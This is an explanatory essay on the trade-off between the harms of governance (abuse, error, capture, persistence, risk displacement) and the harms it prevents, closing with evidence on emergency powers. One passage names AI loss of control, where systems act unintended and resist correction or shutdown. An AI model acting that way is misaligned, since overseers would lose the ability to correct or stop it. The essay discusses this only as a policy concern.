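# Weighing the dangers of governance against the dangers it is meant to prevent

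## Why can giving an institution power to solve a problem create new ones?

Governance means the rules that limit what people, firms and states may do, and the bodies with authority to make and enforce those rules. Governments set up most of these bodies to prevent a harm, as with food inspectors to prevent poisoning and bank supervisors to prevent bank runs. But an institution with enough power to prevent a harm usually has enough power to cause one. Its officials may abuse the power, use it mistakenly, or keep it after the need has passed. Political philosophers, lawyers and economists have long studied this problem, and it now recurs in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people fear what AI could do without strong controls, while others fear how governments could use those controls.

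### The argument in steps

1. An activity threatens harm, and the people engaged in it have too little reason to stop.
2. Reducing the harm takes authority to set rules, information about who is breaking them, and some means of coercion.
3. Authority, information and coercion serve many ends. A register of every printing press in a city helps an official trace a forger, and it helps the same official trace a pamphleteer.
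4. Officials who do pursue the intended end may pursue it badly.
5. The value of a proposed power is therefore the harm it prevents minus the harm it adds, and both amounts depend on who will hold the power and under what constraints.

These problems can arise even when officials are no worse than other people. Madison gave the classic version of this argument in *The Federalist 51*, a New York newspaper essay published in February 1788 to defend the proposed US Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Since people govern people, the designers of a constitution must first give the government enough power to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. Madison considered elections the main control, but he also wanted others, chiefly a division of power among officeholders who each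 have the legal means and the personal motive to resist the rest.

Madison also saw that a safeguard is itself a power, which can go unused or be misused. An absolute veto seemed the natural way to defend a weak executive against a strong legislature, but an executive might lack the resolve to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. Similarly, an independent authority, such as a hereditary ruler, could protect a minority from an unjust majority, but it might side with the majority or turn against both groups. Madison still supported government, arguing that where a stronger faction can oppress a weaker one at will, anarchy reigns as truly as in a state of nature.

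Economists later restated the problem in terms of property. Shleifer (2002), in *The New Comparative Economics*, writes that people need protection from thieves and violent competitors, and that a government strong enough to provide it "can itself become the thief". A society therefore has to limit both the losses from disorder, which private actors inflict when too little restrains them, and the losses from dictatorship, which the state and its officials inflict.

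### Real institutions against real institutions

It is easy to make the wrong comparison when weighing those losses. The economist Harold Demsetz described the mistake in a 1969 article, which the Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length. He complained that policy economists often compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one, find a gap, and conclude that the existing arrangement is inefficient. He called this the nirvana approach. He thought it better to compare the arrangements actually available and ask which comes closest to the ideal.

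The target was Kenneth Arrow, a future Nobel laureate, who had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention, so government or some other body outside the profit system should pay for it. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, compares this reasoning to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other without seeing them skate.

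The objection applies equally to anyone who compares real governments with ideal markets, and the Fraser Institute chapter comes close to doing so. Arrow had pointed out that inventors lacked markets in which to sell off their risks. Demsetz replied that if such markets would cost more to run than they are worth, their absence is no failure. The chapter drops this condition and calls the absence a success, which presumes that the market got it right. Demsetz had made a similar mistake in a 1967 paper on property rights. Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that the paper favored private property after dwelling on the costs of getting a community to regulate a shared resource, but made no effort to estimate the costs of dividing that resource into private property.

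Cole argues that looking only at market failures or only at government failures produces a cycle in which market failures prompt government remedies, the remedies fail, and people call for markets again. Quoting the economist Ronald Coase, Cole says the way out is to accept that the choice is between arrangements that are "all more or less failures".

### Incentives inside agencies

In the 1970s, economists had a well-developed account of why markets fail but nothing comparable for governments. Wolf (1978), an economist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, tried to supply one in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*. He argued that market failure is necessary to justify government intervention but not sufficient, because intervention has predictable failings of its own.

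Giving an agency power can create new problems because the agency lacks the measures of performance that a firm has. A firm gets its money from sales, while an agency gets most of its money from taxes. An agency's product, such as national defence, is also hard to measure. The agency usually has no rivals to compare itself with, and it has no profit-and-loss account. Its managers still need standards for deciding promotions and budgets, so they create their own. Wolf called these standards "internalities", by analogy with externalities, the costs such as pollution that a firm imposes on others and leaves out of its calculations. Internalities bring private goals into an agency's public decisions.

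Officials can do well by standards that no longer serve their agency's purpose, without stealing anything. Budget size is the obvious example of such a standard. In 1972 the head of the US Navy told subordinate commanders to hit newly raised spending targets, since they could lose programmes the following year if they fell short. At the US Postal Service, a postmaster's pay rose with the number of employees, branches and trucks. Technical novelty can also become such a standard. During the Vietnam War the armed services delayed the gunship, a slow propeller-driven cargo plane fitted with guns, by about five years, largely because it looked like a step backwards. Wolf rated it the most effective source of American firepower in the war.

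Wolf argues that politicians also distort the process by creating premature demand for programmes. They earn credit for publicising a problem and legislating a solution, but much less for carrying it out, and their plans often cover less time than it takes to learn whether a remedy exists. Wolf's evidence is mostly anecdote. In the few direct comparisons then available, of fire protection and refuse collection, private producers appeared more efficient. But the results of those services are much easier to measure than a safety regulator's, so the comparisons are a poor guide to how well a regulator would work.

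Such incentives contribute to several failure modes, or ways an institution can do harm or fail at its task. The most important are abuse, error, capture, persistence and risk displacement.

### Abuse and error

Abuse is the deliberate use of a power for ends other than those that justified granting it. Officials can use coercive powers against people they were never meant for, while claiming to serve the original purpose. Shleifer and colleagues found a broad sign of such abuse when they studied the procedures for legally opening a business in 85 countries. Countries with heavier procedures had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better products. Less democratic governments imposed more procedures. Shleifer takes this as support for the view that such rules benefit officials and politicians rather than consumers.

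However, institutions with good motives can also produce bad results. *A Theory of Misgovernance* (Banerjee 1997) models how red tape and corruption can arise under a government that cares only about social welfare. The government has scarce places to allocate, such as hospital beds or licences, and wants them to go to the people who would gain most. Price alone cannot identify these people, because some of them cannot pay what a place is worth to them. The government relies on a self-interested bureaucrat to allocate the places. It can observe little of what the bureaucrat does, but it imposes fines for places that go to the wrong people. The bureaucrat therefore makes applicants queue and fill in forms, because those who value a place most will tolerate the most delay and paperwork.

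In the same model, a government that wanted only money would create less red tape and no corruption, because it would have no reason to forbid its bureaucrats to profit. The model is theoretical and contains no measurements, but it shows why evidence about governments can mislead. Governments often act precisely where markets have failed, so an agency can look bad partly because it took on the hard cases.

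Officials acting in good faith can still misuse power by mistake. They may act against a harm that would not have come (a false alarm) or fail to act against one that does (a miss). They tend to get more blame for misses, because a miss leaves named victims, a date, and a file showing who could have acted. The harm from a false alarm is often a lost or delayed benefit, such as a firm that never opened or, in the standard example of drug approval, a good medicine that reached patients years late. Once officials have acted, outsiders can also seldom tell whether they prevented a disaster or none was coming.

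Uneven blame can lead an official to impose restrictions that aren't worthwhile. Suppose a restriction would do 20 units of harm to the public and prevent a loss of 100. It is worth imposing if the chance of the loss exceeds 20%. But an official trying to minimize blame, who expects full blame for the loss and only a tenth of the blame for the restriction's harm, will impose it at any chance above 2%.

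Fear of blame can also lead governments to do too little. Demsetz thought governments were probably averse to political risk. The Fraser Institute repeats the example of a postal service that politicians could have improved but didn't, because layoffs would have lost them votes. When acting would immediately hurt an organised group, and the harm it would prevent lies beyond the next election, the same caution leads politicians not to act.

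### Capture

Capture occurs when an industry or interest steers the regulator that oversees it. Stigler presented capture as the normal case in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler began with the fact that the state, unlike a firm, may coerce people by taking their money or forbidding conduct. An industry that can use this power can achieve what a private cartel could not. Cash subsidies attract newcomers who want a share, so politically powerful industries tend to seek control over who may enter the market, curbs on substitutes, and official price-fixing instead. Stigler's leading example was the US oil industry. Its import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash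 would have satisfied the industry equally well.

Voters tolerate this because each of them loses little. The quotas cost each of some 200 million Americans about $25 a year, too little to justify studying oil policy, but the refiners gained enough to make the quotas worth campaigning for. A politician who refuses ten large industries therefore faces ten well-funded opponents and gains very little support from voters in return.

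Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway hauls were long (trucks competed mainly on short ones) and where the roads were good. Together, these factors explained half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Wear on the roads does not explain why Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a payload of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations but allowed 14,000 if it served only one.

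From such cases Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. That conclusion went well beyond the evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is a real threat but object that scholars diagnose it from plausible stories and loose correlations. Under their stricter definition, quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, capture occurs only when the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

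A rule does not meet that test just because it suits an industry. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed this to the influence of established stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of that influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had backed the refusal.

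In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter separate weak from strong capture by whether a rule is still worth having despite it. A rule is worth having if its benefits minus its costs reach some threshold. Capture is weak if the rule still reaches that threshold after subtracting the loss that capture causes, and strong if it falls short. With a threshold of zero, a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 40 is still worth keeping if capture causes a loss of 50. If the loss is 70, the public would be better off without the rule. Only strong capture justifies abolition, and Moss and Carpenter suspect that it is rare, partly because court review, public comment periods and a watchful press already prevent much of it.

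They also think firms now press more often to weaken rules than to use them against competitors. That kind of capture leaves the public with too little governance.

The reply makes a stronger case about method than about how often capture happens. An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, concedes that capture is difficult to measure, so a shortage of proven cases does not show that capture is rare. Rules can also favour large firms even when no one has steered them that way. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make US banks safer but imposed compliance costs that led many smaller banks to leave the business.

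### Persistence and displacement

A power can persist after the need for it has gone. A firm that loses money for long enough closes, but Wolf could find no equally reliable mechanism for ending a failed public programme. The programme's staff want it to continue, and its beneficiaries care about it far more than the taxpayers who share the cost. Emergencies make the problem worse because powers gained in a crisis may shrink only partly when it ends, a pattern the economic historian Robert Higgs called the ratchet.

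Regulated firms can also come to defend the rules they operate under. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to US workplace standards on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost of complying now kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule may last for other reasons: inertia, a legislative system that makes any change hard, or broad public support. Longevity alone therefore proves little, since some powers last because the danger they address remains.

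Risk displacement occurs when a measure that reduces one risk creates or worsens another. *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), the standard treatment by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, calls the danger a measure is meant to reduce the target risk and the danger it causes the countervailing risk. It classifies the results by whether the type of harm and the victims stay the same.

If farmers replace a banned carcinogenic pesticide with another carcinogen, the same consumers face the same kind of harm, which Graham and Wiener call a risk offset. A painkiller that damages the stomach replaces one harm with another in the same person, which is risk substitution. A taller chimney that sends smoke to the next town is a risk transfer, because the same harm falls on different people. If the replacement pesticide spares consumers but poisons farm workers, both the harm and the victims change, which is risk transformation.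 The aim is to count both risks before acting and to look for options that reduce both.

Wolf had earlier called the side effects of government action "derived externalities" and explained why governments so often neglect them. Governments work through large organisations with blunt instruments, and political pressure can force them to act before anyone knows enough to foresee the side effects, which tend to appear late and in areas far from the one the policy targets. For example, US aircraft noise standards strained relations with Britain and France over the Concorde, and a 1973 embargo on soybean exports affected talks about American military bases in Japan. Wolf also noted that side effects can be good, citing the economist Albert Hirschman's work on the unplanned benefits of development projects. Counting only the bad ones would bias an assessment against acting.

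### When the harm lies in the future

For an existing problem, Wolf advised comparing the market's actual failings with the potential failings of a government remedy, which means comparing facts with forecasts. If the harm has not yet happened, both sides of the comparison are forecasts, and supporters and opponents of giving an institution power can each choose the forecast that suits them.

Inspectors of steam boilers could count explosions before and after a rule, but nobody can do that for a disaster with no precedent. A decade without a disaster could mean that officials are holding off the threat or that the threat never existed. Wolf noticed a version of this problem in the military, where war is the nearest thing to a market test. The better deterrence works, the less seriously people take the risk of war, and the less pressure the armed forces face to perform. A preventive agency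 could likewise decay without anyone noticing, or grow without anyone being able to show that it should stop.

When an institution's power depends on a forecast, the forecasters gain influence too. In a new technical field, many of them will work for the firms that would be regulated or for the agency that stands to gain the power. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that regulators of complex activities may have to rely on industry for information, with results that favour industry even when the regulators are honest. McCarty adds that such regulation can still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation.

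Waiting for better evidence before giving an institution power is a good response to many problems, but it fails if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself. Acting hastily is also dangerous when the power is hard to take back. Either mistake can lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can reverse, such as a permanent tyranny.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument does not establish that governance is bad on balance, because it identifies a harm to subtract from the benefits of governance without estimating its size. Wolf, who did as much as anyone to catalogue the failings of governments, called it "indeterminate", in general, whether they exceed the failings of markets. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) judges that, despite the evidence of political distortion, regulatory cures are worse than the disease only in some cases.

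In the historical record that Shleifer surveys, countries grew faster over the past millennium under limited government than under autocracy, but publics repeatedly demanded dictators when law and order broke down. A state too weak to keep order can therefore lead to the dictatorship that critics of a strong state feared.

Not all five failure modes count against acting. A regulator also errs when it misses a real danger, and an industry can capture a regulator to keep it idle. Someone who opposes a new power because of these failure modes still has to say what would happen without it and judge that alternative by the same standard.

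### Three dangers from AI

People who propose strong governance of AI mostly have three dangers in mind. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways their developers and users did not intend and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. The second is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The third is power concentration, in which a very small group gains decisive economic, political or military power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A group whose AI systems did that work would need far fewer of them.

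Many proposals would give governments authority over frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) or over the chips and computing power it depends on. This authority could make misuse and loss of control less likely, but it could also give one government or a few approved companies the means to concentrate power. A company that nobody restrains might also acquire those means on its own.

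## How much governance is the right amount, in theory?

If governance can do harm by being too weak or too strong, the best amount usually lies between none and the maximum. Legislatures cannot use economists' models to calculate that amount, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them, but the models help to identify what it depends on.

### The institutional possibility frontier

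In 2003 Shleifer and four other economists (Simeon Djankov, Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta and Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes) put the losses from disorder and from dictatorship on one diagram. Dictatorship is on the horizontal axis. Disorder, which here includes injuries and monopoly pricing as well as theft and fraud, is on the vertical axis. Both axes measure loss compared with a world of perfectly secure property, so the two losses can be added.

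Dictatorship and disorder are broader categories than their names suggest. An industry that gets a regulator to shut out its competitors adds to the losses from dictatorship, because it takes from others through the state. A defendant who bribes a judge adds to disorder. A bribe to an official counts as disorder when a firm pays it to escape the penalty for harmful conduct, and as dictatorship when officials invent a harmful rule so that people will pay to get around it.

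The institutional possibility frontier is a curve that slopes down across this diagram. Each point on it is an institution that keeps disorder as low as possible for a given loss from dictatorship. The curve normally starts steep and then flattens, because a little more power lets a weak state suppress a lot of disorder, while the same increase suppresses less in a strong state. Total loss is lowest where a little more state power would add as much loss from dictatorship as it would remove from disorder, though some of both losses remains at that point.

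Four kinds of institution lie along the curve. In order of increasing state power, they are private arrangements, courts, regulators and state ownership. For example, a company that wants to sell shares might lie to investors. Under private arrangements, the main check is its need for a good reputation the next time it raises money. If there are courts, investors who feel cheated can sue. A regulator can tell the company what to disclose, inspect its books and fine it. Under state ownership, the government takes over inspection, disclosure and the sale. There are also mixed forms, such as a law that lists the required disclosures but leaves investors to enforce it by suing.

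Each step toward more government control fixes a weakness in the one before and creates a new opportunity for abuse. Private arrangements give no official the chance to be corrupt, but they rely on reputation, which does not deter a fraudster who plans to disappear with the money. A court can punish the fraudster, but the richer side may win by hiring better lawyers or threatening the judge. Regulators can develop expertise and act before the harm occurs, and a government can reward them for enforcing the rules, which may make them harder to bribe than a judge with no stake in the case. But they are also open to abuse and capture. Shleifer and colleagues see a good case for state ownership in a few areas, such as prisons, where inmates cannot count on markets, courts or even regulators to protect them.

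In effect, they advise using the weakest institution that can control the disorder. They find the case for regulation strongest where one side of a transaction is much more powerful than the other.

### Why the best point differs

Some societies have better options than others at every level of state power. Shleifer and colleagues call this advantage civic capital, a society's capacity for cooperation, which depends on things like education, equality and a history of working together. Sweden could do tolerably well with either extreme free markets or experiments in socialism, while property in Albania would be insecure even if the country chose the best possible level of state power.

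The slope of the curve, meaning how much order a little more central control adds, matters as much as its position. In twelfth- and thirteenth-century France, local magnates could get almost any court to rule their way, so a little more central control added a lot of order. France came to rely on judges who worked for the state and whose decisions were automatically reviewed. England was more peaceful, so it could leave more to juries and relatively independent judges.

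The United States went through a similar change much later. Until the late nineteenth century it relied mostly on private lawsuits to deal with dangerous or dishonest businesses. Then railways and other large firms grew rich enough to overwhelm the people who sued them, sometimes by bribing judges. Between 1887 and 1917, reformers created regulators for railway prices, food, medicines and workplaces. Shleifer and colleagues think that both disorder and dictatorship may have ended up higher than in the mid-nineteenth century, but that the reforms were still better than relying on the courts alone. A before-and-after comparison can make a useful institution look like a failure if the danger it addresses is growing.

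Shleifer and colleagues conclude that poor countries tend to have more disorder than rich ones but need less regulation, because their officials abuse power so readily that each added power does little to reduce disorder. In the data they cite, heavier labour regulation is associated with higher unemployment, and heavier court procedure with longer delays and no gain in perceived justice. These are only correlations, but they illustrate the main lesson of the frontier, that the case for a power depends on how much danger it would remove, which can be small even when the danger is large.

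### Objections to the frontier

Dallago (2003), in *Comparative Economic Systems and the New Comparative Economics*, argues that two axes are too few. They leave out the competence of the bureaucracy, the public's control over politicians and the structure of industry, so two regulators with identical legal powers could produce very different results. Shleifer and colleagues could reply that civic capital covers such differences. Dallago answers that the theory takes civic capital as given. It assumes people are selfish, and selfish people would leave the work of building civic capital to others. Criminal organisations also need a great deal of cooperation, so more cooperation isn't always better.

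Dallago also objects that the diagram leaves out the cost of moving from one point to another, and that it is unclear who chooses. Shleifer and colleagues often write as if "the society" picks an institution, but they acknowledge that rulers choose institutions that keep them in power, and that the result may be far from the best point. Some research they cite suggests that the oligarchs of 1990s Russia preferred weak institutions because they could profit from the disorder.

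A more basic worry is that analysts can use the frontier to rationalise almost anything. Shleifer and colleagues inferred the shape of medieval France's curve from what historians know about the magnates, rather than measuring it, and the result justifies the system France adopted. With enough freedom to draw the curve, an analyst could justify a different system just as easily. The frontier is therefore more useful for organising a disagreement than for resolving it.

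Shleifer and colleagues accept in the published version of their paper that the curve may not have the usual shape. If part of it bulges outward, the institutions on that part are never the best choice, and a compromise can be worse than either more or less state power. For example, an agency might be strong enough to extort money from honest firms but too weak to stop dangerous ones.

### Why some corruption may be worth tolerating

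The frontier assumes that state power leads to abuse. In *The Choice between Market Failures and Corruption*, Acemoglu and Verdier (2000) explain where one kind of abuse comes from. Like Banerjee, they assume a government that cares only about total welfare.

In their model, everyone either runs a firm or works for the government as an inspector. Each firm produces output worth *y* and chooses a clean or a dirty technology. The clean one costs the owner an extra *c* and gives the public a larger benefit, *b*. The owner gets almost none of that benefit, so without intervention every firm chooses the dirty one. Because the government cannot see which technology a firm uses, it sends inspectors and taxes firms according to the inspectors' reports.

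Let *D* be how much more a firm pays after a bad inspection report than after a good one. An inspector can sell a good report to a dirty firm or threaten a clean firm with a bad one, and either way the firm would pay the inspector up to *D*. The government cannot set *D* to zero, because *D* gives firms the incentive to be clean.

It can instead pay inspectors enough that they would hate to lose the job. Suppose a corrupt inspector collects the whole of *D* as a bribe but has a probability *q* of getting caught and losing both the bribe and the wage *w*. An honest inspector earns *w*, while a corrupt one expects (1 − *q*)(*w* + *D*), so an inspector does at least as well by staying honest if *w* is at least *D*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The wage has to match the bribe if half of corrupt inspectors get caught, and has to be nine times the bribe if only a tenth do.

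Hiring more inspectors also helps. A firm that expects an inspection will go clean to avoid even a small penalty, and a small penalty supports only a small bribe. The best bureaucracy can therefore be larger when inspectors are corruptible than when they are not. Suppose *y* is 4 and *c* is 1. If inspectors were incorruptible, the best policy would employ a third of the population as inspectors at a wage of 2, with *D* also at 2. (The share is so large because each inspector visits only one firm.) If they are corruptible and *q* is 40%, keeping them honest would take a wage of 3, which the government cannot afford. It does better to employ 38% of the population, which lowers *D* to 1.6 and the necessary wage to 2.4. A larger and better-paid bureaucracy can thus be the cheapest way to keep officials honest, though an outsider might assume that they were enriching themselves.

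Inspectors produce nothing, so intervention is worthwhile only if the benefit of clean technology is large enough. With the same figures, *b* has to exceed 3 if inspectors are incorruptible and 3.5 if they are corruptible. If *b* is 3.2, the government should intervene only if inspectors are incorruptible. If *b* is 5, it should intervene in either case.

Acemoglu and Verdier then suppose that a minority of inspectors are unusually good at hiding bribes. The government doesn't know who they are, so it could deter them only by paying every inspector the very high wage they require. If they are few, the best available policy is often to pay a cheaper wage that keeps the majority honest and accept that the rest will take bribes.

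That argument does not excuse widespread corruption. Acemoglu and Verdier think it fits occasional defence procurement scandals in rich countries much better than business licensing in Lima or the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, where most officials may have been corrupt and it is hard to see what major market failure they were correcting. The model also covers only the milder dangers of governance. Its inspectors can waste money and weaken a policy, but they cannot use their powers to silence critics or keep a ruler in office.

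### The cost of reaching a decision

The value of a power also depends on how many people have to agree before anyone can use it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) available on Econlib. They imagine someone choosing a decision rule for a group without knowing who will win or lose from its later decisions.

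This person faces two burdens. The first is the harm from other people's decisions, which is greatest if any single member can act for the whole group. If any resident could order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense, for instance, the town would spend far too much on streets. The harm falls as more members have to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity, because nobody has to accept a decision that harms them.

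The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises as more members have to agree, and very steeply near unanimity, where each member can hold out for most of the gains. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about a simple majority, and they thought different decisions call for different rules. When a decision could take away someone's property or basic rights, getting close to unanimity is worth a slow process.

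Sometimes collective action is better than leaving people alone only if the number of votes required is neither too low nor too high. Suppose a seven-member commission could close dangerous factories. If any one member could order a closure, factory owners would be at the mercy of the most hostile or corrupt commissioner. If all seven had to agree, one stubborn or bribed member could keep a deadly factory open. The power might be worth granting only if a closure required, say, four or five votes. People who disagree about whether a government should have a power may therefore do so because they expect it to use different voting rules.

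Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning works best when people could find themselves on either side of a future decision. They acknowledged that it has little relevance to a society where one class or ethnic group can expect to stay in control. A dominant group has no selfish reason to choose rules that protect everyone else.

### A worked example

As an invented example of the trade-off, let *g* be the strength of governance, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible). Suppose that the risk of the catastrophe governance is meant to prevent is 10% × e^(−2*g*), where e ≈ 2.718. As *g* increases, this risk falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose also that governance has a 3% × *g*² risk of causing a different catastrophe, such as a permanent tyranny, which rises slowly at first and then faster. Assume that the two catastrophes are equally bad and that at most one can happen, so the total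 risk is the sum of the two risks.

| Strength of governance (*g*) | Total risk | Total risk if the 3% becomes 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.75 | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 10.4% |

In the original case, the best *g* is about 0.75, with a total risk of about 3.9%. If governance is three times as dangerous, the best *g* falls to about 0.45, with a total risk of about 5.9%. Full governance is then slightly worse than none, but moderate governance is still much better than none. A serious risk from governance is therefore a reason to change the amount, but not necessarily to zero.

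The best *g* can be zero under other assumptions. In this example, the first steps towards governance add almost no risk, because *g*² is tiny when *g* is small. If the risk from governance were 20% × *g* instead, even the first step would do no good, and the best *g* would be zero. It would also be zero in the original case if creating an authority of any strength added a fixed risk of more than about 6 percentage points, because governance lowers the total risk by at most that much. Someone who wants no governance at all should therefore argue that even the first steps are dangerous, not just that the strongest version would be terrible. They might argue, for example, that a weak agency would inevitably grow into a strong one.

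### What the models leave out

The example assumes that everyone knows both curves. Nobody knows them for an unprecedented danger, and people can reasonably disagree about them by a factor of three or much more. If a government believed the 3% figure and chose 0.75, but the truth were 9%, it would face a total risk of 7.3%. If it made the opposite mistake, it would choose 0.45 and face about 4.7%. Either choice would still be better than no governance, but with other curves a mistake could be worse than doing nothing.

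The models also barely account for time. They compare one set of institutions with another as if a society could always switch later, which is wrong if a catastrophe or a tyranny would be irreversible.

Finally, some reforms reduce both kinds of harm. A society that is not on its frontier can have less disorder without more dictatorship, or the reverse. Shleifer and colleagues think that many poor countries could scrap their rules on starting a business and reduce official abuse with little increase in disorder. Boettke, Coyne and colleagues (2005) argue in *The New Comparative Political Economy* that long-term improvement comes from shifting the frontier itself. One of their examples is private commercial arbitration, which settles disputes between traders without giving the state more power. In the worked example, a safeguard that cut the 9% to 3% would reduce the lowest achievable risk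 from 5.9% to 3.9%. It would also raise the best *g* from 0.45 to 0.75, so people who want stronger governance have as much reason to support such safeguards as people who fear it.

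## How often are powers granted against a threat abused or kept?

The worked example used made-up figures of 3% and 9% for the danger from governance. The nearest real evidence comes from states of emergency, in which a government takes on extra powers to deal with a war, disaster or epidemic. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014, so researchers have many cases to compare.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

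Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, were the first to test across countries whether states of emergency are associated with democratic decline. They found that, among 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Erosion here means a decline in a country's democratic qualities, which can stop well short of dictatorship.

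The 59% is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 5% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, the chance in an emergency year would be about 8%, so most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

The figure may also overstate the effect of emergencies, because governments that already want to weaken their opponents have more reason to declare one. Suppose that 20 of 100 democracies have such a government. Half of those 20 declare an emergency, but only a tenth of the other 80 do. Suppose also that 30% of the ill-intentioned governments erode democracy and 2% of the others do, whether or not they declare an emergency. Democracy would then erode in about 18% of the countries with an emergency and 5% of those without, so emergencies would appear to more than triple the risk even though they had no effect on it.

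Researchers can adjust for observable differences, such as national income, but intentions are hard to observe. Lührmann and Rooney therefore compare an emergency to a fever. It may be a symptom of a democracy already in decline, and it may also speed up that decline.

A terrorist attack could damage a democracy even if its government never declared an emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers three ways attacks might weaken a democracy, one of them through emergency powers. It tentatively concludes that the other two matter more: attacks speed up the growth of the state's machinery of repression, and they encourage a populist politics hostile to democratic competition.

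Undeclared emergency rule biases the estimate in the opposite direction. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government under Narendra Modi relied on so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only declared emergencies would classify such years as normal, making declared emergencies look less harmful by comparison.

### Does it matter how the powers are written?

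About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, which determine who can declare an emergency, on what grounds, and who gets which powers. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) combined six elements of these provisions into an index of how much power they grant, and sorted the world's constitutions into six types.

Bjørnskov and Voigt later studied the effects of emergency powers using natural disasters, which make a cleaner test than political crises because governments don't choose when they happen. *Emergencies*, their 2022 paper, reports that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. They had not expected this, and suggest that the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic human rights also suffered more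 where it was easier to declare an emergency.

However, countries do not adopt constitutions at random. A country with a domineering executive may also have poor hospitals and badly built housing, which would raise the death toll under any constitution. The result is better evidence against the claim that strong emergency powers save lives than for the claim that they cause deaths.

Governments also break the rules on emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and found that 115, or about 13%, were unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. Oddly, so were governments that needed the approval of a second chamber of parliament, possibly because every extra requirement is another rule they can break.

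The 13% is a poor measure of abuse because a permissive constitution can make almost any emergency lawful, and a government facing a real disaster might skip a required vote without harming anyone.

### Violations during Covid-19

The pandemic reduced the selection problem, because nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. At the start of May 2020, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency.

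Amanda Edgell and colleagues at the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, tracked what 144 governments did with their powers. Their index, which the review *COVID-19 and democracy* describes as widely used, covers violations such as discriminatory measures, emergency powers without a time limit, and media restrictions. A strict lockdown does not count as a violation if it applies equally to everyone and has a legal basis and an end date.

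*COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* summarises V-Dem's results up to mid-2021. In the second quarter of 2020, 48 countries, about a third of those tracked, had no violations or only minor ones. A year later, 83 countries did, more than half. Over the whole period, 44 countries had major violations, and 30 of them were autocracies. Most democracies had minor or moderate violations, so democracy made serious abuse less likely but did not rule it out.

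Edgell and colleagues found no sign that governments with worse violations had lower death rates. Governments that restrict the media may also hide deaths, which would make violations look more effective than they were, so the lack of any apparent benefit is stronger evidence that violations did not help. The finding suggests that governments did not need to abuse their powers to control the disease. It does not show that lockdowns were useless, because the index measures how governments abused their powers, not how strict their lockdowns were.

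Safeguards had costs too. In some democracies, courts forced governments to withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus.

### The ratchet

Even a government that uses its emergency powers properly may fail to give them up. Higgs developed the idea of this ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of the US federal government. In a crisis the public demands action and the government expands, and afterwards it stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Some new agencies survive, along with the groups that benefit from them, and later governments can cite the court rulings that approved the new powers. Higgs thought ideology mattered most, because people who have lived with a larger government come to accept it.

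Federal spending after the First World War fits this pattern. It rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at around $3 billion in the mid-1920s. Adjusted for inflation, that was still about two and a half times the 1916 level. However, much of the increase went to interest on war debt and benefits for veterans, which gave officials little new power.

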